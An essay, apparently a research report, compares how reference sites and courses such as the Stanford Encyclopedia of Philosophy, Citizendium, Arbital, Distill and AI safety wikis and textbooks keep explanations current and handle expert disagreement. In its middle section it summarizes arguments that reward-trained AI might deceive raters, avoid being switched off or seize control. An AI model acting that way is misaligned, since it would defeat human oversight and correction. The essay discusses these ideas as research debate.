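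At the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, volunteer subject editors choose the topics, invite experts to write about them and read the drafts, sometimes several times (*Past Contributing Subject Editors*). Authors must revise their entries after publication. In 2016 the deadline was exactly four years after publication, or sooner if research had moved on significantly (RealKM, 2016). Under the encyclopedia's current *Guidelines and Policies for Entry Content*, authors are expected to update their entries every four to five years, and to make timely revisions whenever an editor, another philosopher or a reader makes a valid criticism. If an author misses the date agreed for such a revision, the editors may move the entry to the archive until the author has dealt with the criticism.

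The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy automates much of its follow-up with contributors. According to its description of its publishing model, the system tracks every entry, works out who owes work and when, and emails reminders. When a revision arrives, the subject editor sees the old and new versions side by side, with the changes highlighted, and accepts or rejects the revision. The system also saves a copy of the whole encyclopedia every quarter so that scholars can cite a version that will not change.

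Two rules about content also reduce the work. Entries should not keep getting longer, so an author who adds new research may have to cut older discussions. They should also be as self-contained as possible, so that a change to one entry is less likely to spoil another. The disadvantage is that entries are long, averaging 12,000 words, and are intended for advanced undergraduates. Arbital's short, connected pages could help less experienced readers, but were harder to change without spoiling other pages.

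The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (SEP) had 1,401 entries in January 2014 and nearly 1,800 by the summer of 2023, the latest total on its website. Its *What's New* (2026) lists 14 new entries and 76 revised ones between 11 August and 10 November 2026. Only seven of the revisions were limited to the bibliography. At that rate, authors would make about 300 revisions a year, or one per entry about every six years. This is slower than the SEP's rules require, and three months may not be typical, but there were still more than five revisions for every new entry.

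Like the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (SEP), Scholarpedia put named experts in charge of refereed articles, but it stalled. Its curators could revise their articles whenever they liked, whereas SEP authors have deadlines and get reminders. The SEP also had 132 people on its editorial board by 2014, so it depended much less than Scholarpedia on its founder's contacts for recruitment. These differences probably explain much of why the SEP has been better maintained, although Stanford's name and money must have helped.

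### Staff and endowment

In January 2014 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy had the equivalent of 2.75 full-time paid staff, or one for about every 500 entries, according to its *Open Letter to Professional Scholars*. The encyclopedia's 1,680 authors and its subject editors were unpaid. The letter attributes the small staff to software that the team developed with federal grants between 1998 and 2003. The two main grants from those years totaled $660,300.

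The volunteers probably do more work than the staff. If revising a 12,000-word entry takes 20 hours, which is only a guess, 300 revisions a year take 6,000 hours, or three full-time posts. That excludes the time subject editors spend reading. RealKM notes that relying on unpaid people means some entries take a long time.

*The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy Experience* (Zalta and Nodelman, NISO, 2010) puts the encyclopedia's budget at $200,000 a year. US prices have risen by roughly half since then, so that would be about $300,000 today. To cover the budget permanently, the encyclopedia set out to raise an endowment of $4.125 million and spend 5 percent of it each year. Libraries around the world were to provide $3 million, and Stanford would raise the rest from private donors.

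The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (SEP) is free, so a library's readers can use it whether or not the library pays. To overcome this problem, the SEP's *Open Letter to Librarians* asks for only three annual payments, of $5,250 each from US and Canadian universities that offer a doctorate in philosophy. Stanford promises to return the money if the project ever ends. The letter also warns that if the plan fails, the SEP may have to consider partnering with a commercial publisher.

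The plan mostly worked. The endowment made the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (SEP) less dependent on its university, though Stanford still provides some of its funding. By 2008 the SEP had raised $3.425 million, including $500,000 from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US government agency. Few libraries joined after that. Five percent of the money raised is about $171,000, which left a gap of about $29,000 a year. Individual members, who pay $5 to $25 a year for nicely formatted PDFs, covered part of the gap, and Stanford paid the rest. The SEP's home page still lists three Stanford offices among its funders, along with the library fund, individual donors and a gift from the O.C. Tanner Company.

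### What depends on philosophy

The SEP's schedule suits a subject that changes slowly. If its 1,800 entries went out of date every six months, keeping them all current would take 3,600 revisions a year, and each author would have to go through a 12,000-word entry twice a year. At 300 revisions a year, only 150 entries would stay current. The autumn 2026 revisions include entries on the ancient philosopher Porphyry and on Aristotle's psychology, where a two-year delay probably does little harm. A harder test will be "Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence", a new entry from October 2026. Its author would not normally have to update it until 2030 or 2031. If it needed an update much earlier, the author would have to notice.

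Even in a fast-moving field, some pages change slowly. Suppose 800 of a site's 1,000 pages explain settled material such as Bayes' rule and need revising only every ten years, while the other 200 cover current research and need revising every six months. At four hours per revision, the settled pages take 320 hours a year and the research pages take 1,600. The total is 1,920 hours, which is less than one full-time job. Revising every page every six months would take four full-time jobs. To get this saving, writers have to keep settled ideas and recent results on separate pages.

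The SEP's academic standing probably explains why its authors work for free. Its entries appear on course syllabuses, and when the editors searched Google for the titles of their first 100 entries, 75 percent came up at the top of the results. Students and colleagues will read a revised entry under the name of the philosopher who maintains it. A new site can't promise this, but the SEP didn't have this standing in 1995 either. Its host institute at Stanford supported it for two years before it won its first large grant, and Kwong-loi Shun, the founding editor for Chinese philosophy, served from 1997 to 2025. Few new projects can expect a funder or a volunteer to be that patient.

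The library plan depended on hundreds of universities having philosophy departments and libraries that buy books for them. A young research field has no such group to ask, but it may have a few wealthy donors, and the sums needed are fairly small. An endowment of $6 million with a 5 percent payout would provide $300,000 a year. Ordinary grants are a riskier way to fund upkeep, since most of the SEP's lasted only two or three years and a site has to raise money again each time one ends.

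A site covering a faster-moving field could copy the SEP's deadlines, reminders and archived versions, and pay a small staff to run them, but it could not count on unpaid authors to revise the pages. In the 1,000-page example, the 200 current pages need 400 revisions a year from people who follow the latest research closely, and those people are usually busy doing research themselves.

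## Writing one shared page when experts disagree

Deadlines and reminders can get a page revised, but they don't help when two competent people would revise it in opposite directions. In AI alignment this could easily happen to a page on whether AI systems trained by reinforcement learning will seek reward or power. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a system's actions and adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The score is the reward, and one simple form of the adjustment is

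θ ← θ + α × R × ∇log π(a|s)

Here θ is the system's internal settings, π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in situation s, R is the reward, and α scales each change to the settings. A reward of 10 changes the settings ten times as much as a reward of 1. Researchers agree on the formula, but not on what goals a system will have after millions of these changes.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagines a company that trains a very capable system on many tasks, with people rating the results. The raters make mistakes, so a system that understands its situation can score higher by doing whatever they will rate well than by always being honest. Such a system might eventually take control from people so that nobody could lower its reward. Cotra thinks a system that had picked up other goals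 would have similar reasons to take over. The argument assumes that the company takes only fairly basic safety measures.

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a system will not, by default, come to value reward for its own sake. In the formula, R only affects how much the settings change. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do this, such as recognizing rubbish and steering towards the bin. The robot might end up with a goal involving rubbish, and might even avoid the button if pressing it would change that goal.

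Turner's and Cotra's positions overlap more than the titles of their papers suggest. Turner's argument does not show that trained systems are safe, because a system with goals other than reward could still find power useful for many of them. Cotra could also reply in Turner's terms that training should strengthen the computation that predicts what raters want, because those predictions lead to reward on every task. A good shared page would explain this overlap and then the remaining disagreement.

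### Wikipedia's neutral point of view

Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view rule, an article should describe the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. Editors therefore do not have to decide who is right. They should rely mainly on independent secondary sources, such as review articles by people who did not do the research themselves. They may not add original research, which includes combining two sources to reach a conclusion that neither states.

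When editors disagree, they argue about the sources on the article's talk page and can invite outsiders to comment. In a dispute about organic food, preserved in Wikipedia's *Archive 57*, an editor named Yobol objected that others had decided how much weight each side deserved and then looked for sources to support that decision. Yobol thought editors should summarize the best medical sources whatever the outcome, and that if none of those sources found organic food superior, then that was the neutral point of view.

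Neutrality in this sense can be quite one-sided. Science-Based Medicine's *Wikipedia vs Quackery* praises Wikipedia for following the scientific consensus and expecting anyone who disagrees to back up their view with science. This works well in medicine, where many reviewers have no stake in a particular treatment.

An editor using this method would have far fewer suitable sources for the reward page. Cotra and Turner both published on forums where alignment researchers argue with each other, and many of the replies are there too. Wikipedia sometimes accepts self-published work by established experts, so the editor could probably cite both. But the editor would also need independent sources to show how much weight each view deserves, and many of the people who know the subject well enough to write one have already taken a side.

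Wikipedia's article on AI alignment illustrates another problem. It has cited *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), a peer-reviewed paper by Turner and colleagues, for the claim that optimal agents seek power in many environments. The paper measures power roughly as how well an agent could do from its current position, averaged over many possible goals. In a simplified example, an agent can either let somebody switch it off or stay on and choose among three other outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to serve its goal best, staying on is better for three goals out of four.

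The theorem is a good source by Wikipedia's standards, but it is about optimal agents, and Turner's later forum post disputes whether training produces agents that pursue reward in this way. An editor can therefore cite the theorem easily but may have to defend citing the post, even though Turner worked on both.

Wikipedia's ban on original research would also exclude the suggestion of how Cotra might answer Turner, unless someone had published it elsewhere. The ban keeps out editors' private theories, but on an explanation platform, a comparison like this may be the most useful part of the page.

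### An expert ruling on homeopathy

Other platforms offer at least five alternatives. On the reward page they would work as follows.

| Method | What a contributor does | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ruling | Argues on a discussion page, then accepts an expert's decision | One page with the expert's answer |
| Signed entry | Writes a whole article under their own name | Cotra's article, Turner's article or both |
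| Lenses | Writes a rival page and leaves the old one alone | Tabs, with the most-liked page first |
| Claims | Writes a precise statement or gives it a probability | The statement and people's probabilities |
| Published exchange | Comments on a paper or answers a comment | Comments, replies and an editor's summary |

Citizendium had experts rule on disputes, and its homeopathy article was a hard test of this approach. Dana Ullman, a leading advocate of homeopathy, had already argued about the subject on Wikipedia. A complaint in Wikipedia's *Requests for arbitration/Homeopathy* accuses Ullman of repeatedly adding a biased account of a 1997 study. Wikipedia banned Ullman indefinitely from its homeopathy articles. HaeB reports that Ullman then wrote large parts of Citizendium's article and praised the site's policies on real names and experts.

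Citizendium's *Talk:Homeopathy/Archive 2* records a September 2008 argument between Howard Berkowitz, an editor for engineering and computers, and Ramanand Jhingade, a homeopath. Jhingade said that results in patients were enough evidence. Berkowitz had no authority over medical content, so he asked for a ruling from an editor in health sciences or "healing arts", a category that mostly covered alternative medicine. He added that constables could enforce such a ruling but not make one. Jhingade thanked him for the advice and decided to apply for a higher status.

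This was a sensible response to Citizendium's rules. According to RationalWiki's *Citizendium*, a detailed but hostile account, practitioners of alternative medicine could become editors if they had a licence to practise. Academic editors usually needed a doctorate or a tenure-track post. Neutrality also meant something different on Citizendium than on Wikipedia. Brian Long, another member, reminded the two sides that the site should not take a stand, even one that 95 percent of credible scientists endorsed.

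By October Berkowitz was arguing with Ullman and still hoping that a neutral editor would get involved. The article won approval anyway, and Citizendium featured it on the main page in January 2009. HaeB reports that the site indefinitely banned one member for "unprofessionalism" after they asked for the approval to be revoked. Later that year, contributors made the article somewhat more balanced. According to RationalWiki, after Sanger left in 2010, the Editorial Council replaced the article and barred all edits to it for a year.

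An expert ruling can settle a dispute only if people already agree on which experts have authority, and Citizendium had given medicine and alternative medicine separate experts. The Signpost's *Citizendium analysis* (2007) describes the site's approved chiropractic articles as a compromise between a chiropractor and several physicians. That compromise may have settled the wording, but it could not show who was right.

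Citizendium would have had to choose someone to rule on the reward page. A specialist in reinforcement learning might never have studied AI takeover, and an alignment researcher might already favour Cotra or Turner. Neither Cotra's position nor Turner's is comparable to homeopathy, so ruling for one would hide a real disagreement among researchers.

### Separate pages for separate views

Citizendium also had a way to avoid rulings. The Signpost reported in 2008 that some topics had a place for signed articles, which only experts could write and which could be "biased". Cotra and Turner could each write one for the reward page. Readers would get two coherent arguments instead of a compromise, and each author would get credit.

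But neither author would have to answer the other's best point. Cotra might spend 3,000 words on raters' mistakes and Turner as many on how training shapes goals, leaving a beginner to work out where they disagree. A single signed survey, such as an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, avoids this if its author is fair to both sides. Referees can check for fairness, but a small field may have few referees without a view of their own.

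Arbital and LessWrong let people write alternative pages, called lenses, on the same subject. Readers see them as tabs. Somebody who dislikes a page can write a new lens instead of rewriting the old one and arguing with its author. On LessWrong, readers' likes determine the order of the tabs, so a better page can in principle move to the front.

This order can keep a lens on top just because it came first. Suppose 100 people a month open the reward page. All of them read the first lens, and 10 also read the second. If 5 percent of readers like the first lens, it gains five likes a month. If 20 percent of the second lens's readers like it, it gains only two. Readers of the second lens are four times as likely to like it, but it falls further behind every month. Ranking lenses by the share of readers who liked them would help, although a lens with very few readers could then reach the top by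 luck.

The meaning of a like is also unclear. If one lens is an introduction for beginners and another is a technical rebuttal, the introduction could get more likes and come first because more people can follow it, and readers might conclude that its author had won the argument. Lenses also make prerequisites harder to use, as Arbital's interchangeable pages did, because Cotra's and Turner's lenses would teach readers to expect different things.

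### Putting probabilities on claims

Arbital's "claims" were meant to show disagreement more directly by letting users estimate how likely each one was to be true. For the reward page, a claim might be "AI systems trained by reinforcement learning will seek reward".

The site has to show each person's answer, because an average can hide the disagreement. If ten people say 90 percent and ten say 10 percent, the average is 50 percent, the same as if all 20 were unsure.

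Even separate answers can mislead when a question is loosely worded. Suppose two researchers both think advanced systems are 90 percent likely to act to raise their scores when they know how they are being graded, but only 20 percent likely to value reward for its own sake. Asked whether such systems will "seek reward," one researcher takes the phrase in the first sense and answers 90 percent, while the other takes it in the second and answers 20 percent. The page then shows a 70-point gap even though they agree on both claims.

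Precise claims avoid this, and if events will settle a claim by a known date, the site can also score the answers. A common penalty is (p − o)², where p is the probability a person gave and o is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it does not. A person who gave 90 percent to a false claim gets a penalty of 0.81, while one who gave 60 percent gets 0.36. But the easiest claims to settle are usually narrow, such as whether a particular model will cheat on a particular test. Cotra's conclusion is about more capable systems under certain conditions, and waiting for events to settle it would mean risking a takeover.

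A probability also leaves out the reasons for it. Cotra and a supporter of Turner might both give a high probability to power-seeking, one because they expect the AI to pursue reward and the other because they expect it to pursue some other goal. They would seem to agree, but might recommend different changes to training.

### Distill's published exchange

Distill tried organizing a debate. In May 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues published *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered very slightly to make a model misclassify it. Many researchers thought this happened because of flaws in the models, which better training might remove. Ilyas and colleagues argued that images contain patterns that people can't see but that help predict the right label, and that small alterations can flip these patterns.

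To test the idea, they altered images of dogs, for example, so that a model would mistake them for cats, and labelled those images "cat". They then trained a new model on these apparently mislabelled images. It still did well on ordinary images, which it should not have if the alterations had been meaningless.

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) came out three months after the paper it discusses. Distill had invited other researchers to comment, and six people wrote six comments. Olah edited the comments and organized the discussion, and the paper's authors answered each one. Some commenters spent weeks on new experiments, and some changed their minds, in a few cases more than once. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first, but each rebuilt the main experiment and found that it worked.

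They also found limits to the result. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, examined a version of the experiment with randomly chosen wrong labels. The new model was right 88 percent of the time, but faint traces of ordinary, sturdier patterns could explain at least 23.5 of those percentage points. Goh found no sign of this in another version, where each class always received the same wrong label. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that were bugs, and a new model learned nothing useful from them.

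Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues then narrowed their thesis in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They listed claims they had not meant to make, including that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They meant that fixing bugs would not remove all adversarial examples. They promised to make this explicit in the paper, but its title suggests the stronger claim, and most people will remember the title better than the clarification.

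This exchange did more to resolve a disagreement than anything on Citizendium's homeopathy page. The participants had a definite result to argue about, shared code and data, and an editor who made sure both sides could respond before publication. They also got credit, because other researchers could cite each comment separately. Distill's editors wrote in 2021 that reviewers would put in far more effort when the paper seemed important and their work would count as a scientific contribution.

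In a similar exchange about the reward page, Turner could be invited to comment on Cotra's argument and Cotra to reply. Researchers could test parts of the dispute on existing models, but they could not simply rerun an experiment on the much more capable systems Cotra describes. The exchange would also be a record of what people thought at the time. A newcomer two years later would still need someone to turn the paper, the comments and the replies into an explanation, and to add whatever happened since.

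### Fixing the vocabulary too soon

All these methods depend on shared terms, and a popular page can make a field adopt the wrong ones. Newcomers learn a definition from the page and design experiments around it. Later editors cite those experiments as evidence that the definition is standard, and ideas that do not fit it become harder to express. If the reward page defined "reward-seeking" as valuing reward for its own sake, researchers might test only for that and miss a system that chased high scores for another purpose, such as getting its developers to release it.

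Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks made a complaint of this kind in one of the comments in Distill's discussion. They argued that researchers who study adversarial examples had too narrow an idea of "robustness". They wanted the word to cover other failures on unfamiliar data as well as those caused by tiny, deliberate changes to an image. The researchers whose paper was being discussed agreed that such changes are only a very small part of what models should withstand. A precise definition had made experiments easy to compare, but it had probably also drawn attention away from other failures.

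People without shared definitions talk past each other. In Citizendium's *Talk:Homeopathy/Archive 5* (2008), for example, Ullman wanted to explain the homeopaths' "vital force" as something like the body's "immune and defense system", and wrote that remedies could "tonify" an overactive one. Berkowitz answered that "immune system" already had an exact meaning in medicine, and that he had no idea what "tonify" meant. Until they agreed on the words, they could not usefully discuss whether a study supported the claim.

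The faults in a precise definition can also be easier to find than those in a vague one. In another comment for Distill, Goh used the paper's formal definition of a feature to construct a mixture of a sturdy, useful pattern and a fragile, useless one. The mixture counted as both fragile and useful under the definition, even though neither pattern was both. The authors accepted that their theory allowed this, although their experiments ruled it out as an explanation of the results.

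The reply seems stronger the more a page can define its terms without choosing between the theories that use them. The reward page could separate three meanings of "seeking reward": behaving in ways that earn high scores, planning to raise the score, and valuing the score for its own sake. Cotra's argument depends mainly on the second meaning, while Turner mainly denies that the third will arise by default. Readers could then see that both may be right about some systems. The list might still omit the distinction that turns out to matter most, so its writers would need to date it and let others add to it.

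## What the alignment field has built so far

People who work on AI alignment have built wikis, a large collection of answered questions, and courses with their own textbooks. Volunteers wrote some of this material, but a few people with a salary or a grant did most of the sustained work. The table applies the three tests of success to the best-documented projects.

| Project | Who paid | Others wrote a substantial share | People read it | Kept up after five years |
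|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong's wiki and tags | LessWrong's own team | Probably | Probably | Yes, with much staff work |
| Effective Altruism Forum wiki | Effective altruism funds | Barely | Yes, about a minute at a time | Unclear |
| AISafety.info | Two funds, then small donors | Yes, including paid fellows | Yes | Barely |
| AI Safety Atlas | Open Philanthropy and another donor | No | Yes, mainly students | Too new to judge |

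### LessWrong's wiki and the rescue of Arbital

LessWrong originally had a companion wiki, which ran on the same software as Wikipedia. In September 2020 the LessWrong team was moving its contents into the forum's new tags. A tag page has a description of a topic and a list of posts about it. In *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki*, Ruby counts 76 old pages that became new tags and 111 that had to be merged by hand with existing tags. The rest became "wiki-only" pages, which have no list of posts. According to *Latest and Greatest Wiki-Tag Updates*, the team transferred more than 500 pages, and the clean-up took dozens of hours even after software had done what it could.

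The tags gave forum users a reason to visit these pages. But a tag page is mainly for finding posts, so it can be useful even if its description is one sentence long and explains nothing.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, described the Arbital website as "slowly rotting away" in *Proposal*, an exchange about wikis with the essayist Gwern. Its search had broken, and restrictions in Google's hosting service made it very hard to fix. By early 2025 nobody could register or log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, had kept a faster copy of Arbital for years, but it left out many features, including the choice between lenses.

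In February 2025 LessWrong's team and MIRI moved Arbital's public pages to LessWrong. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* describes which features came with them:

| Available for new pages | Read-only, on imported pages |
|---|---|
| Lenses | Guides and paths |
| Likes for pages and lenses | Prerequisites |
| Custom summaries, shown when a reader points at a link | Faster and slower versions of a page |
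| Red links to pages nobody has written yet | Other relationships between pages |
| Claims that readers can give a probability | |

A writer working on a single topic can use any of the features in the first column. Most of those in the second need many pages that fit together, which Arbital never had enough writers to produce. The features kept are therefore the ones that a small number of contributors can use.

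LessWrong previously let people vote on individual edits, hoping to reward good contributors. The announcement says this "didn't quite work out" but doesn't give a reason. Probably too few people saw the edits for votes to reward the editors. One commenter asked for a prominent feed of recent changes, arguing that a community of editors would treat it as their home and use it to encourage each other.

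The team also pointed out that votes on edits would not have shown readers which pages were good, even if the system had worked. Likes now do this by determining the order of pages on a list of concepts. But they add nothing to the author's karma, so the change helped readers but removed the small reward for writing. Much of the early ranking came from two people who went through the list and liked the pages they thought deserved attention.

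It is unclear how much editing followed the import. The team invited people to finish stubs and incomplete pages, but set a "substantially higher bar" for changes to Arbital's best pages, especially those written in one author's voice. This protected Yudkowsky's writing but gave newcomers the least room to contribute to the most-read pages. A commenter wrote that the central problem of any wiki is deciding which edits to accept, but added in a footnote that the question "does anyone care about this wiki?" comes first.

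### Personal pages on a shared site

Before the import, Habryka had been thinking about how to get LessWrong's users to write more pages like Gwern's, which Gwern keeps revising for years. Other people can keep linking to a revised page as the current account of an idea, while a forum post is tied to the day it was published. LessWrong had never really let users create personal wiki pages, mainly because readers would have had no good way to find them.

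Gwern was sceptical about wikis with several versions of each page. People who dislike Wikipedia's need for consensus keep starting such wikis, and Gwern did not know of one that had really succeeded. Most wikis have too few editors to maintain even one version, so the rival versions are abandoned. The successful ones generally have one consensus version of each page, maintained by a small group. But Gwern also thought LessWrong's users wrote for personal reasons and would find working on an anonymous consensus page unrewarding.

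Gwern proposed combining the two. Each topic would have a consensus entry that anybody could edit, followed by entries that only their authors could change. Somebody might start with a two-line clarification, link to it from comments, and gradually build it into an essay. Gwern's example was Alex Turner's claim that reward is not the optimization target. Turner could keep a personal entry on it that collected related posts, and if the phrase became standard jargon, somebody could copy the entry into a new consensus page.

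Habryka replied that this didn't address what the pages should be about. In his view, wikis thrive when their subject divides up in an obvious way, and decay when people could reasonably divide it in many ways. A video game's programmers, for example, have already separated enemies from levels, so the fans who write its wiki know which pages it needs. Gwern answered that a personal entry would not need a consensus entry above it, so people could divide the subject however they liked and sort it out later.

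Alignment is a clear case of Habryka's problem. In a funding application on Manifund, some textbook writers listed terms that confuse their students, including "specification gaming", "reward misspecification", "reward hacking" and "proxy gaming". A wiki could reasonably have one page for all four, or four pages that repeat much of the same material. Mathematicians argue less about this, because a definition usually settles what a page is about. Gwern's plan would let people put off the decision, but a newcomer would then have to work out which personal entries were about the same thing.

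LessWrong's lenses let individuals write their own explanations of a topic without Gwern's strict separation between a consensus entry and personal ones. Lenses don't resolve his first objection, because on a wiki with few editors, few topics will have more than one lens.

### The Effective Altruism Forum wiki

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI risk. Its forum has a tag-based wiki, like LessWrong's, that covers AI safety among many other subjects. Funders hoped the wiki would help newcomers learn and would organize research scattered across blogs and journals.

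*External Evaluation of the EA Wiki* (Sempere, 2021) is the most careful public study of any of these projects. Pablo Stafforini, who led the wiki, and Max Daniel, who had written the case for the second grant, commissioned the study and read it before publication. Sempere spent 50 to 80 hours on it, comparing the grants with page views, word counts and each user's edits.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
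| Grants | $17,000 and $34,200 |
| Words by September 2021 | About 115,000 |
| Of these, by Stafforini | 65,000 |
| Imported from an earlier project | 32,000 |
| By volunteers | 18,000 |
| Page views, October 2020 to October 2021 | 68,627 |
| Average time on a page | 77 seconds |
| Stafforini's work | 1,040 to 1,800 hours a year |

The wiki cost about $0.79 per word Stafforini published, which is within the range professional writers charge. It cost $0.75 per page view, compared with about $0.10 per view for Rob Miles's YouTube videos on AI safety, although a video view is hardly equivalent to a view of a short wiki page.

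Readers spent about as long on the wiki as Stafforini did. Two estimates of the readers' total for one year were 1,800 and 1,016 hours, and multiplying the views by the average time gives nearly 1,470. Sempere disliked this roughly equal ratio, because Stafforini was more experienced than most of the readers and could have been doing research.

Reading time may be a poor measure of a wiki's value, though. Sempere points out that a search engine can save somebody hours in a few seconds. A clearer page takes less time to read, so rewriting a confusing page could make the ratio look worse. Readers can also keep using a page after its author has stopped working on it. If traffic stayed the same for five years without further writing, readers would have spent roughly five hours reading for each hour Stafforini had spent on the wiki, although some pages would be out of date.

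The average visit lasted 77 seconds, enough to read about 300 words at an ordinary speed, so most visitors were probably looking something up. Stafforini had mostly written short entries, which suit that use. He told Sempere he could keep up with new research, but only because few of the entries were substantial enough to need updating. Once most of them had grown into full articles, he might not have time to maintain them all.

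The forum also offered prizes in an "editing festival". *The EA Forum Editing Festival is over!* reports that traffic rose and dozens of people added tags to posts, but that tagging then fell back to its earlier rate and three people made almost all the edits to the wiki's text. Sempere counted the wiki edits of 142 users named in a post about the festival and found that 106 had made none. Stafforini had made 2,142 and the researcher Michael Aird 734, together about 91 percent of the total. The forum let people vote on edits too, and Stafforini was surprised that this seemed to make no difference.

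Stafforini's share was about 67 percent, the same as Urs Schreiber's share of nLab's edits in 2020. But Schreiber was taking notes for his own research, while Stafforini was mostly writing for other people. Stafforini's working week fell from 35 hours to 20 in the months before the evaluation, and Sempere suggests that he may have burnt out because he felt nobody appreciated the wiki.

Sempere concluded that the funders' two hopes had mostly not come true yet, but that the wiki was probably still worth funding because it might become more useful as the community grew. This is a reasonable bet for a project about a year old. But the case for newcomers as writers was already weak, because most people who edited were experienced members and newcomers could contribute just as easily by writing a comment or a post.

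### AISafety.info and paid distillation

AISafety.info answers questions about the risk that AI could cause human extinction or a similar disaster. Rob Miles started it under the name Stampy. Each page answers one question, so the writer has a small task with an obvious end. The writer also knows from the question what the reader wants to learn, which Yuan did not know when asked to write for Arbital.

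Volunteers had been working towards AISafety.info for about three years when it began to pay writers in 2023. The second of its "distillation fellowships" promised at least five places, each paying $2,500 a month for three months of full-time work, for a total of at least $37,500. The writers improved existing answers and added new ones, while volunteers built most of the software.

*Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI* reported that AISafety.info had received about $46,000 from the funder Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. The site had about 300 answers online and hundreds more in progress. The funding works out to roughly $330 per published answer, though volunteers wrote some of the answers and the money also paid for drafts. AISafety.info got several hundred explanations for about a third of the money Arbital had raised.

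The site had 15,000 visitors in 30 days, before the team had done much to attract them. The team expected far more once Miles promoted the site in his videos.

The project has come close to running out of money. AISafety.info's *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal for $40,000, warned that "Stampy is about to die". The team had cut its spending from $12,000 a month to $6,000. The appeal's page shows $395 in donations. The project was publishing as recently as February 2026, when *Alignment Research Feed* listed its new article on representation theorems, a topic in decision theory.

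The team told donors that it wanted to improve its chatbot, make videos, translate articles, run events and write more articles. The list did not include revising the roughly 300 answers it already had. The team may have left this out because donors would rather pay for something new, but such omissions are also how a site's old pages end up with no one maintaining them.

Contests have also paid for explanations, but a prize covers one piece of writing and leaves nobody responsible for it afterwards. In AISafety.info's *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, an organizer said that two earlier contests for AI safety arguments and public materials had not inspired the fellowship. As far as the organizer knew, those contests had no clear outlet for their entries. Fellows, by contrast, had a site to write for and colleagues to edit their drafts.

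Researchers have also repeatedly called for more distillers. The textbook writers mention these calls in their Manifund application and say that experts still put most of their effort into research, which carries more prestige. Olah and Carter said much the same in 2017. Asking for volunteers does not change what researchers get credit for, and the field's more productive projects have hired people instead.

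### Courses and textbooks

BlueDot Impact, a training organization, runs some of the best-known alignment courses. Its AI Safety Fundamentals course gave students a reading list of papers and blog posts, and groups around the world copied it. Compiling the list took much less work than writing new explanations, and the organizers could replace an outdated reading by changing a single link.

This convenience made the course harder for students. Markov Grey, who had joined five course groups as a student or discussion leader, found that about half the participants had usually left by the fourth week. Often only two or three of the original 10 to 12 were coming regularly at the end. Many complained that the readings took far longer than advertised. One post would assume ideas from another, which linked to several more, and authors used different words for the same thing. Grey was raising money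 for an alternative when he reported this, and people leave courses for many other reasons, but the complaints are what one would expect when nobody has edited the readings to fit together.

The alternative was a textbook, *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), which covers the field in nine chapters, from AI capabilities and risks to governance and technical research. The team worked on it for seven or eight months without funding, then for six months with money from Open Philanthropy and a grant that Ryan Kidd arranged through Manifund. Grey, the only full-time member, had previously been a fellow at AISafety.info.

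According to Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas*, more than 400 students had used the text by early 2025, and readers rated the newer chapters 4.2 out of 5 and the older ones 3.7. AI Safety Atlas' *Impact* later reported more than 1,000 students and projected 7,300 independent readers a year. These are the team's own figures, but several courses chose the book again, which is better evidence than praise. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Atlas* (2025), a directory entry last changed in July 2026, lists the project as active.

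The team called it "a big risk" that the text would go out of date faster than they could revise it by hand. They estimated that thoroughly updating a section took at least 20 hours, and each chapter has three to five sections. Updating all nine chapters would take 540 to 900 hours, and doing so twice a year would take 1,080 to 1,800 hours, most of one person's working year. The team asked for €94,000 to fund a year in which one person would update every chapter once, write another and make several videos. They had also begun using AI to search and summarize new research.

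The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, has a textbook by its director, Dan Hendrycks, with a print edition and an accompanying course. *Featured Projects* shows that groups took the course in the spring and summer of 2025 and spent the last four weeks on their own projects. The book concentrates on general subjects such as safety engineering and collective action. It covers evaluations, monitoring and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) in a single subsection, while the Atlas covers them at much greater length.

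Both textbooks fail the writers test, because a small team wrote each one. This probably helps their readers, since a small team can choose one set of terms and keep the chapters consistent. Teachers also assign the books to new students every term, and the students' questions show which passages need work. The alignment field's most successful explanations therefore seem to be among its least collaborative.

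### Where people learn the field

The projects' own figures are hard to compare because some count visits, while others count page views or students. If 1,000 students each spent 20 hours reading the Atlas, that would total 20,000 hours, more than ten times the highest estimate for a year of reading on the Effective Altruism Forum wiki. The 20 hours is a guess, but a course can involve a lot of learning even with few visitors.

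University groups offer newcomers personal help as well as reading. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (Khire, yix and colleagues) reports that more than 15 members found roles in AI safety that year. The organizers call the year exceptional, and some of those members might have found roles anyway. They advise other groups to look for promising people in their introductory programme and invest heavily in them. BlueDot has also moved beyond reading lists. Posts listed in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) describe short research projects by its students and $50,000 in small, quick grants, alongside courses on AI strategy and governance.

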